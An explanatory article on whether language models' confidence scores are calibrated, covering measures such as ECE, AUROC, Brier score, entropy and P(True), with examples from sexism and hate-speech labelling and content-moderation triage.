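# Whether the confidence of language models is calibrated, and why uncertainty measures can mislead on contested categories

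## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the match between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. If it rains on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, those forecasts are well calibrated. The same test applies to a classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories. Of the labels it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) traces the idea to meteorology and reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their probability. It rained after eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were a little too low.

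Platforms and researchers use large language models to sort text into categories such as sexist, hateful or offensive, and often take the model's confidence as a sign of which labels they can trust. These categories are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about how to define them or whether they apply to a given text. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) lists satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language among the hard cases. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos gave classifiers a dataset's own definition of hate speech. Up to 28% of the predictions changed, but performance did not consistently improve. The question is whether a model's confidence on such categories is calibrated, and whether a user can rely on it to find the labels that are wrong.

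### From a prompt to a decision

To use a language model as a classifier, a user writes a prompt that contains a rule or definition, the text to judge and the permitted answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave each answer a letter, such as (A) or (B), so that a single token (a word or part of a word) stands for it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the user can treat the probability of "B" as a confidence score, reading it as the chance that answer B is correct. The user can also get a confidence score in other ways, such as asking the model to write down a percentage.

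Users mostly want a model's confidence score for triage. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes how TikTok does this. The company sets two thresholds on the predicted probability that a video breaks a rule. The system accepts the label "violation" above the upper threshold and "no violation" below the lower one, and people label everything in between. The engineers looked for thresholds that let the model label the most videos while keeping overall quality at least as good as human labelling alone. Human work fell by 85% for misleading promotions and 52% for clickbait, but only 27% for sexually suggestive content, a category the company treats as complex or subjective. TikTok uses the labels to help train other models and to measure how common violations are, but the labels alone do not trigger a video's removal.

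According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), this is the dominant way to divide labelling work between models and people, and earlier studies reported cost savings of 50 to 96% from it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that social scientists also increasingly use language models to label text at scale. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that no threshold, in any of the languages examined, caught most hate speech without also flagging a lot of harmless text. People therefore have to review the doubtful cases, and because reviewers are scarce, there is little alternative to some form of triage for hate speech.

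Accepting a model's high-confidence labels and having people check the rest requires confidence scores with two properties. The first is calibration, which means that a user who accepts labels with 90% confidence can expect one in ten to be wrong. The second is ranking ability, which is how well confidence separates correct labels from incorrect ones. Wrong labels need lower scores than correct ones so that the errors end up among the labels people check. A score can have either property without the other.

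Silva Filho and colleagues explain that calibrated probabilities let a user choose a decision threshold in advance, without any experiment. Suppose that wrongly flagging a comment does four times as much harm as missing a bad one. The best policy is then to flag a comment only when the probability of a violation exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. The user can apply that threshold directly to the model's scores only if about 80% of the comments scored 0.8 are violations.

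### The definition, on a small table

The modern use of these ideas in machine learning goes back to Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They called a classifier perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all labels it gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct, so about 80 of 100 labels given at 0.8 should be right. Guo and colleagues compared an older image classifier of five layers with a newer one of 110 layers on the same pictures. The smaller network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks to be well calibrated on tasks with two possible labels.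 Much of the later work on language models adopted both the definition and the method of measuring calibration.

Suppose a model labels 200 comments as sexist or not sexist. A researcher compares each label with a reference label, which is the human label treated as correct. (How far to trust the reference label when people disagree is a separate problem.) The researcher then groups the model's labels by confidence.

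| Confidence | Labels | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All (average 0.835) | 200 | 154 | 0.77 | 0.065 |

The model is calibrated at a confidence of 0.60. At 0.95, a user would expect five errors in 100 labels but gets 15. The model is overconfident overall, meaning its average confidence (83.5%) is higher than its accuracy (77%). Underconfidence is the reverse. The 15 errors at 0.95 matter most for triage, because they are about a third of all the errors and a user who accepts every label above 0.9 will never see them.

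Accuracy alone does not show whether a model is calibrated. A model that is right 95% of the time is still overconfident if it gives every answer a confidence of 1.0, while one that is right only half the time is calibrated if its confidence is always 0.5. Yet published evaluations tend to report only accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine had results on dozens of tests, but none had a calibration figure. The GPT-4 report had included one, but later releases dropped the practice.

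The definition applies to groups of labels, so one wrong label at 0.95 does not show that 0.95 was the wrong number, just as a dry day does not refute an 80% forecast of rain. It also covers only the label that the model chose. Silva Filho and colleagues call this weaker property confidence calibration, and complain that authors often mistake it for full calibration. The two are equivalent when there are only two categories, but not when there are more. If the categories are hateful, offensive and neither, for example, a model may be calibrated on its first choice but far off in how it splits the remaining probability between the other two.

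### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Real confidence scores take many values, so few labels share exactly the same score. Researchers therefore group the scores into bins, such as ten of equal width, and treat each bin like a row of the table above.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the point at (0.60, 0.60) lies on the diagonal, while those at (0.80, 0.75) and (0.95, 0.85) fall 0.05 and 0.10 below it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many labels each bin holds. A large gap may involve only a few labels, so some authors add a histogram of the counts.

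Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \bigr|$$

*M* is the number of bins, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number of labels in bin *m*, *N* the total number of labels, and acc<sub>m</sub> and conf<sub>m</sub> the accuracy and average confidence in bin *m*. In the example, the result is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.065, where zero would mean perfect calibration. Guo and colleagues took the measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues, and it has since become the usual one.

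ECE has known weaknesses. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, an ECE of 0.10 can mean overconfidence or underconfidence. Opposite errors within one bin can also cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If half the labels in a bin are five points too confident and half are five points too cautious, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 answered the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, most of the scores fell on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because a small shift in a boundary moved a large block of answers into another bin. Kadavath and colleagues use bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, whereas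 Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

### Ranking ability and AUROC

ECE does not measure whether the wrong labels are the ones with low confidence. The usual measure of that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

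$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence of a correct label} > \text{confidence of an incorrect label})$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet on the one with the higher confidence. AUROC is how often you win, with ties counted as half a win. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and a score of 1 means you always win.

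Pairing each of the 154 correct labels in the example with each of the 46 incorrect ones gives 7,084 pairs. The correct label has the higher confidence in 3,355 pairs and ties in 2,334. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (3,355 + 1,167)/7,084, or 0.64, which is a little better than chance.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of correct labels that pass a threshold against the share of incorrect labels that pass it, for every possible threshold (*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, 2026). The curve is directly relevant to triage because, with a good confidence score, lowering the threshold lets most of the correct labels through before many incorrect ones.

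An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than correct ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.33 for the probability that Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, gave to its own answers to questions about obscure people and things. On these questions, accepting the model's most confident answers would have been worse than accepting answers at random.

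AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their level. Subtracting 0.3 from every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.64 but raises the ECE from 0.065 to 0.235. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge have also long distinguished ranking ability from calibration. They call ranking ability "resolution", as *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) notes.

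### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines both properties. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* of each label and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every label gives a score of 0.25. Because the score squares each error, it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong label scores 0.90 at a confidence of 0.95, but only 0.36 at 0.60. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting anything other than the true probabilities cannot improve the expected score.

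*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives a useful breakdown of the score. It applies when all the labels in a group have the same confidence, as in each row of the table:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

The reliability term penalizes miscalibration. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. The resolution term rewards sorting labels into groups that differ in accuracy. It is the weighted average of the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy *a*, and is related to the psychologists' term but is not the same quantity. The uncertainty term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on how often the model is right. For the table, the three terms are 0.006, 0.009 and 0.177, and the Brier score is 0.174, nearly all of it from the uncertainty term. A difference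 in Brier score between two models can therefore come mostly from a difference in accuracy, even though people often read it as a measure of how good their confidence scores are.

### Why no single score is enough

A model that attaches 80% confidence to every one of 1,000 comments and labels 800 of them correctly is perfectly calibrated by the definition, but its confidence cannot distinguish the 200 errors from the correct labels. All labels fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect label is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the threshold for automatic acceptance is 0.75, all 200 errors are accepted, and if it is 0.85, people have to check all 1,000 comments. The model's Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.174 of the model in the table, even though that model's confidence carries at least some information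 about where the errors are.

A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes, but people could plan better with forecasts that differ from day to day. Calibration is easily confused with ranking ability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for calibration by comparing two models that are both right 90% of the time and preferring the one whose errors stand out from its correct answers, but that is a difference in ranking ability. Their illustration of perfect calibration, a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, has no such ability.

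Something close to this happened when Srey and colleagues trained a small network to convert raw confidence scores into probabilities of being correct, using answers they had already checked. One of the scores was the probability Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave that its own answers to science questions were true. The conversion cut the ECE from 0.38 to 0.03 but left the AUROC at 0.48. Anyone who looked only at the ECE would have seen a large improvement, even though the score was still no better than a coin toss at finding errors.

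A model can also be poorly calibrated and still rank its correct labels above its incorrect ones. Suppose a model attaches 0.99 to every label it gets right and 0.95 to every label it gets wrong, and is right 80% of the time. The AUROC is 1. The average confidence is 0.98, so the model is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.18 in ten equal bins. Yet a user who knew to put the threshold at 0.97 would catch every error. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme case, with 10,000 answers on which confidence never rises above 0.001 and the AUROC is still 1. Among the models that Srey and colleagues tested, Ministral-3-8B came closest to this pattern on the questions about obscure subjects, with an ECE of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.87. For triage, poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor ranking, because checking a sample of labels is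 enough to show where the threshold belongs, whereas no threshold helps when correct and incorrect labels have the same scores.

Which model scores best can also depend on the measure. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, compared six open models on the choice between male and female pronouns in sentences about occupations, with human judgments of gender bias as the reference. GPT-J had the lowest ECE, 0.076. Falcon3 had the lowest Brier score, 0.356, but its ECE was twice that of GPT-J.

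In content moderation, such a disagreement between measures can decide which system a platform trusts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice and a confidence value instead of text. In one task, the models picked which rule of Facebook's hate-speech policy a sentence broke, if any, using five similar cases that had already been decided as a guide. Laya had a slightly better Brier score than Jev (0.214 against 0.223), but its AUROC was 0.57, close to chance, while Jev's was 0.75.

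The uncertainty term explains the contradiction. Laya was right on only 22% of the sentences, and a constant confidence of 0.22 would have earned it a Brier score of 0.172, which is better than its actual score. Jev was right on 51%, and its confidence scores did better than the best constant, which would have earned 0.250. The two models also differ when only choices with a confidence of at least 0.8 are accepted. Jev had that much confidence in 35.5% of cases and was correct in 76% of them, while Laya had it in 5.2% of cases and was correct in 28% of them.

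## How confidence is read from a language model

Researchers can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways, because the model has no single built-in score. The resulting scores can conflict for the same label. Some scores rise as the model becomes more certain, while others fall. Researchers can test any of them for calibration and ranking ability.

This section uses one example throughout. In *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, Dutta and Banducci (2025) had five open models classify tweets about British politics as sexist, anti-sexist (challenging sexism) or neither. The writer of one tweet claimed that many Conservatives had resorted to misogynist slurs because they were terrified of a certain politician. Suppose a model gives this tweet hypothetical probabilities of 0.90 for "sexist", 0.07 for "anti-sexist" and 0.03 for "neither".

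### Token probability

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model assigns to the token that expresses the label, 0.90 in this example. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's interfaces return these probabilities as natural logarithms, or "logprobs", as Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) explain in *Certain but not Probable?* A logprob of −0.105 is a probability of e<sup>−0.105</sup>, or about 0.90.

The labels rarely receive all the probability, because the model could also start its answer with "The" or "This". If the three labels have probabilities of 0.855, 0.0665 and 0.0285, they add up to 0.95, and dividing each by 0.95 gives the figures in the example. The division hides how much probability went to other words. Even if the labels added up to only 0.1, "sexist" could still come out at 0.90, although the model was probably about to write something else.

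A label may also take several tokens, as "anti-sexist" probably does. Its probability is then the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Interfaces return these probabilities for the sequence the model wrote, but not for every possible alternative. The lettered answers that Kadavath and colleagues used avoid this problem. They also stop the model from dividing its probability between wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". If the prompt about the tweet left the wording open, the 0.90 might split into 0.50 for "sexist" and 0.40 for "misogynistic". The highest token probability would drop to 0.50, although the model would be no less certain about the kind of tweet.

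A token probability is the chance that the model will write a word, which may differ from the chance that a statement is true. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Both answered "heads" in all ten runs, with a probability of almost 1, and asking for a fair coin made hardly any difference. Treating a label's probability as the chance that the label is correct is therefore an assumption that needs testing.

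The probability also depends on what the model has already written. Suppose the model explains its reasoning before it gives a label, and nine out of ten explanations conclude with "sexist". Once an explanation has reached its conclusion, the matching label is nearly certain, so the token probability can be close to 1 on every run even though one run in ten produces a different label. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, warn of a similar effect within an answer, where the tokens that follow an early mistake may still be very probable given that mistake.

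### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are over all the possible labels:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

For the tweet, the three terms are 0.095, 0.186 and 0.105, so the entropy is 0.386 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With three labels, entropy ranges from zero, when one label has all the probability, to ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when the labels are equally likely. A reported entropy well above 1.10 nats therefore cannot come from three label probabilities. Some authors, including Toney-Wails and Wails, use base-2 logarithms, which would make the entropy of the example 0.557 bits.

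Entropy is computed over all the answers the model could give for a tweet, so it stays the same whichever answer the model writes. If the model wrote "neither" on one run, the token probability of that answer would be 0.03, but the entropy would still be 0.386. For this reason, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, use "uncertainty" for the spread of a model's predictions and "confidence" for its estimate of how likely a particular prediction is to be correct. Shorinwa and colleagues, like much of the field, treat the two terms as mostly interchangeable.

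Entropy and the highest token probability always rank tweets in the same order of confidence when there are two labels, but may rank them differently when there are three. For example, one tweet might have label probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and another 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has the lower top probability, so a user going by token probability would send it to a human reviewer first. But the second has the higher entropy, 0.95 against 0.69, so a user going by entropy would send that one first.

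### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln p_i\right)$$

*L* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of token *i*, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is one half. If the model answers with the single token "sexist", which has a probability of 0.90, the perplexity is 1/0.90, or 1.11. For one-token answers, perplexity is the reciprocal of the token probability, so both measures rank tweets in the same order of confidence.

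In longer answers, perplexity also depends on the tokens around the label. Suppose the model writes "The tweet is sexist", with probabilities of 0.99 for each of the first three tokens and 0.90 for the last. The perplexity is 1.03, because the three near-certain tokens lower the average. If the model instead starts with "sexist", again at 0.90, and adds 19 tokens of explanation with a probability of 0.5 each, the perplexity is 1.94. A difference in perplexity between a terse model and a wordy one may therefore reflect their style more than their confidence in the labels.

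Without averaging over length, longer answers score lower because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every extra token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that averaging has worked well in practice but has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Other methods weight each token by how much it contributes to the meaning. In a labelling task, it is easier to make the model answer with one token.

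### Sampling agreement

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different labels. Sampling agreement is the share of *n* runs that return the label in question:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of runs that return the label}}{n}$$

In the example, about nine of ten runs will return "sexist" on average. There is a 35% chance that all ten do, a 39% chance that nine do, a 19% chance that eight do and a 7% chance that seven or fewer do. The same tweet may therefore score 1.0 in one batch of runs and 0.8 in the next.

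Agreement between runs also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that setting. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.90 to 0.99. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so all ten runs agree however low that token's probability is.

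An agreement score based on few runs can take only a few values. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested three models on whether statements were hateful, and most of the agreement scores were 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5, which leaves very few places to set a threshold. Raising the number of runs from 3 to 13 improved the AUROC, but it levelled off below the AUROC for token probability.

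Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompt or the examples in it from run to run. For two of the three models, they always took the most likely token, so any disagreement came from the changes to the prompt. Agreement across varied prompts is a different quantity from agreement across identical prompts, although both go by the same name. Sampling works even when the interface returns only text, and it can also detect disagreement between explanations, which the token probability of the final label misses.

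### Entropy over meanings

When a model answers in free text, ordinary entropy counts every wording as a separate outcome. In the version of the example with 0.50 for "sexist" and 0.40 for "misogynistic", the entropy is 1.00 instead of 0.386. Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping answers by meaning first. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Fewer than 20 are often enough.
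2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If the model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy over wordings is 0.94. Merging the first two answers, which mean the same thing, reduces the entropy to 0.33. In the tweet example, merging "sexist" and "misogynistic" brings the entropy back to 0.386.

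The method depends on grouping answers accurately. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the smaller model had judged equivalence correctly in 92.7% of cases on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Those were short factual answers, and grouping opinions about sexism is harder. Dutta and Banducci used a model of the same kind to match free-text answers to their three labels. They give "I think the speaker shows slight sexist attitude" as an answer that means the same as "sexist". Treating the two as equivalent ignores "I think" and "slight", the only words in the answer that express doubt.

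If token probabilities are unavailable, a user can replace them with the share of samples in each group. Ten runs give an entropy of 0.325 if nine return "sexist" and one returns "anti-sexist", and zero if all ten return "sexist". Both estimates are below the true 0.386, partly because labels missing from the sample add nothing to the estimate. According to Liang and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues showed in 2026 that the usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low and proposed a correction. When the labels are fixed and each is one token long, grouping has no effect, so semantic entropy equals predictive entropy.

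### Jensen-Shannon divergence between prompts

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities are apart. Applied to the same tweet under two prompts, it shows how much the wording of the instructions affects the model. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of label probabilities and *M* is their average, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

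It is zero when the two sets are identical and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when they have nothing in common. (With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1.)

Suppose that a more detailed prompt changes the probabilities from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The divergence is 0.06, and the label is still "sexist". Suppose instead that the second prompt swaps the first two of the original figures, so that "anti-sexist" has 0.90. The divergence is then 0.42. The entropy is still 0.386 and the highest token probability is still 0.90, so neither measure would reveal that the label had changed from "sexist" to "anti-sexist". It is useful to know about such a change when a category is contested, because two reasonable people might well word the definition differently.

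A low divergence means only that the change of wording has little effect on the model. The divergence also depends on which probabilities are compared. Dutta and Banducci compared the average probability of all the tokens in each answer, rather than the probabilities of the three labels, so their figures can reflect changes in the answer's phrasing as well as changes in judgment.

### Stated confidence

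A user can also ask the model for a percentage. Zhang and colleagues had models answer in the form "Yes, 80%" and used the number as the confidence score. For the tweet, a model might write "sexist, 95%". This number need not match the 0.90, because the model generates "95" like any other text and might write "85" on the next run.

When language models state their confidence as a number, they tend to choose round ones. Shorinwa and colleagues, summarizing earlier studies, report that most fall between 80 and 100%, often in multiples of five, much like the numbers people give. Because rounding gives many labels the same score, thresholds of 91% and 94% may select exactly the same labels.

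The prompt may also affect the confidence a model states. Zhang and colleagues put six worked examples in their prompts, with confidences of 60, 70, 90, 70, 60 and 90%, an average of 73%. Where they describe the distribution in detail, the models' stated confidence was mostly between 70 and 80%, lower than the range in the survey. The models may have been copying the examples as much as assessing their own answers, but the researchers did not test this.

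### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues developed P(True), a measure that draws on both stated confidence and token probability. The user gets an answer from the model, then shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). In a variant, the prompt also includes five of the model's own sampled answers, which improved its judgment on tasks with short answers.

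For the tweet, the second prompt would contain the text, the proposed label "sexist" and the two options. The result might be 0.70, which can't be derived from the 0.90 because the question is different. The three label probabilities must add up to 1, so they only compare the labels with one another. P(True) is calculated for each label separately, so the values for all three might be 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 1.20. In principle, this could reveal that a tweet fits two categories or none, which the first set of probabilities would not show. But P(True) is also the probability of a token, so the wording of the second prompt can affect it too.

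### Classifiers trained on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a much smaller classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model's answer is correct. For the tweets, the researcher would run the model on a set that people had already labelled, record the activations, mark each of the model's labels as correct or incorrect, and train the probe on the results. The probe can then use the activations for a new tweet to estimate the probability that the model's label is correct.

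Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, P(IK), short for "I know", to estimate from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and ten labeled "I don't know". They trained the whole model along with the predictor. This method also labels lucky guesses "I know". A model that picked one of three labels at random would be right a third of the time, so on the tweets a P(IK) of 0.33 could reflect random guessing.

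Researchers look inside the model because its output loses some of the information in its activations. Liang and colleagues point out that different activations can lead to the same token probabilities, and that different wordings can have the same meaning. Two tweets that both get probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 might have different activations, and no calculation on those three numbers could reveal the difference.

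In practice the gain may be small. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether three open models answered questions correctly. They started with features based on the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, activations and the contributions of individual parts of the network. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.910 on trivia questions, but only from 0.796 to 0.807 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which is closer to choosing a label from a list. All the classifiers learned from answers the researchers had already marked right or wrong. Standard measures that use the same parts of the model never did better than the trained classifiers, and often did worse.

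### The missing reference label

The annotators labelled the tweet about misogynist slurs "anti-sexist", so the model's answer, "sexist", counts as an error. If they had chosen "sexist", the token probability would still be 0.90, the entropy 0.386 and the perplexity 1.11, because these measures are calculated from the model's probabilities over possible outputs, without the reference label. Stated confidence and P(True) are also outputs of the model and do not depend on the label either. All these measures can indicate errors only if the model tends to be less certain about the tweets it gets wrong, and a user can find that out only by checking a sample against reference labels.

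Using several measures at once adds less evidence than it may seem to. In the one-token example, the token probability, entropy, perplexity and expected agreement all follow from the same three numbers, so if all four indicate high confidence, they count as only one piece of evidence.

Probes are the main exception, because most of them learn from reference labels. Some instead learn to predict another measure, such as semantic entropy, to avoid repeated sampling. But a probe trained on reference labels has no other standard of correctness. If the annotators had marked tweets that condemn sexism as sexist, the probe would learn to rate the model's answers as reliable when they repeated that mistake.

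### What a user needs access to

| Measure | Value for the tweet | More certain when | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.90 | Higher | Token probabilities |
| Predictive entropy | 0.386 nats | Lower | Token probabilities |
| Perplexity | 1.11 | Lower | Token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement | About 9 in 10 | Higher | Text from repeated runs |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.386 nats | Lower | Repeated runs, ideally with token probabilities |
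| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.06 or 0.42, depending on the second prompt | Lower (more stable) | Token probabilities under both prompts |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the model writes | Higher | Text |
| P(True) | Depends on a second prompt | Higher | Token probabilities |
| Trained probe | Depends on its training | Higher | Activations and, usually, reference labels |

Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can use every measure in the table. Customers of a commercial model normally cannot see its activations, and they may not get token probabilities either. In 2025, according to Toney-Wails and Wails, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Entropy computed from those 20 is slightly too low, because the rest of the vocabulary has to be grouped into a single "other" category. Twenty tokens will usually be enough when the model chooses among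 three lettered labels.

Access is more restricted for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A user on OpenAI's developer forum noted in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model since o1-preview had offered logprobs. In January 2026, another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned logprobs for classification labels if reasoning was switched off, but not if structured outputs were also turned on. That option forces answers into a fixed format, so it is an obvious choice for labelling. A thread from spring 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, a user reports in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Gemini 2.0 Flash also rejected a request for logprobs.

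These are customers' reports about particular models, and access to probabilities has varied with the version and settings. The safest check is to send a test request to the exact model with the settings planned for the labelling. If it returns no probabilities, the user can still ask for a stated confidence or count labels over repeated runs. The user can also estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question ten times and counting the "true" answers. Label counts can likewise replace the label probabilities in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. But ten runs allow only eleven possible scores and cost about ten times as much as one.

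## Whether language models know when they do not know

Calibration is easiest to test on questions with one agreed answer, such as exam questions and trivia, because a confident wrong answer is clearly the model's error. Confidence scores do help predict errors on these questions, but how much they help depends heavily on the format of the question and on how the developer trained the model. If they didn't help here, there would be little reason to trust them on sexism or hate speech.

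### The first tests

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions about science, stories and common sense. They also tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on question answering. For each question, they calculated the probability that the model would write out each listed answer, then divided it by the total for all the listed answers.

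| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large (0.7) | Main set | 27% | 0.244 |
| BART (0.4) | Main set | 30% | 0.225 |
| T5 (3) | Main set | 31% | 0.231 |
| UnifiedQA (3) | Main set | 77% | 0.095 |
| UnifiedQA (11) | Main set | 82% | 0.067 |
| UnifiedQA (3) | Harder set | 44% | 0.222 |
| UnifiedQA (11) | Harder set | 48% | 0.175 |

Most of the confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the model was wrong. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models were not well calibrated. Their ECE figures include the answers the model did not choose. The usual measure counts only the chosen answer and would probably have given higher figures. The larger UnifiedQA model was more accurate and better calibrated than the smaller one, whereas Guo and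 colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated.

Part of the problem was wording. In one question about a character who had practised for months, the model gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When the researchers replaced "devoted" with "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94.

Kadavath and colleagues reduced this problem by using lettered answers. They tested four Anthropic models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, the biggest model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five worked examples, but was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer.

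The large models were also well calibrated on difficult questions, including the logic problems in LogiQA, which were hard for them, and the questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration. These results are the best evidence that a language model's probabilities can reflect what it does not know.

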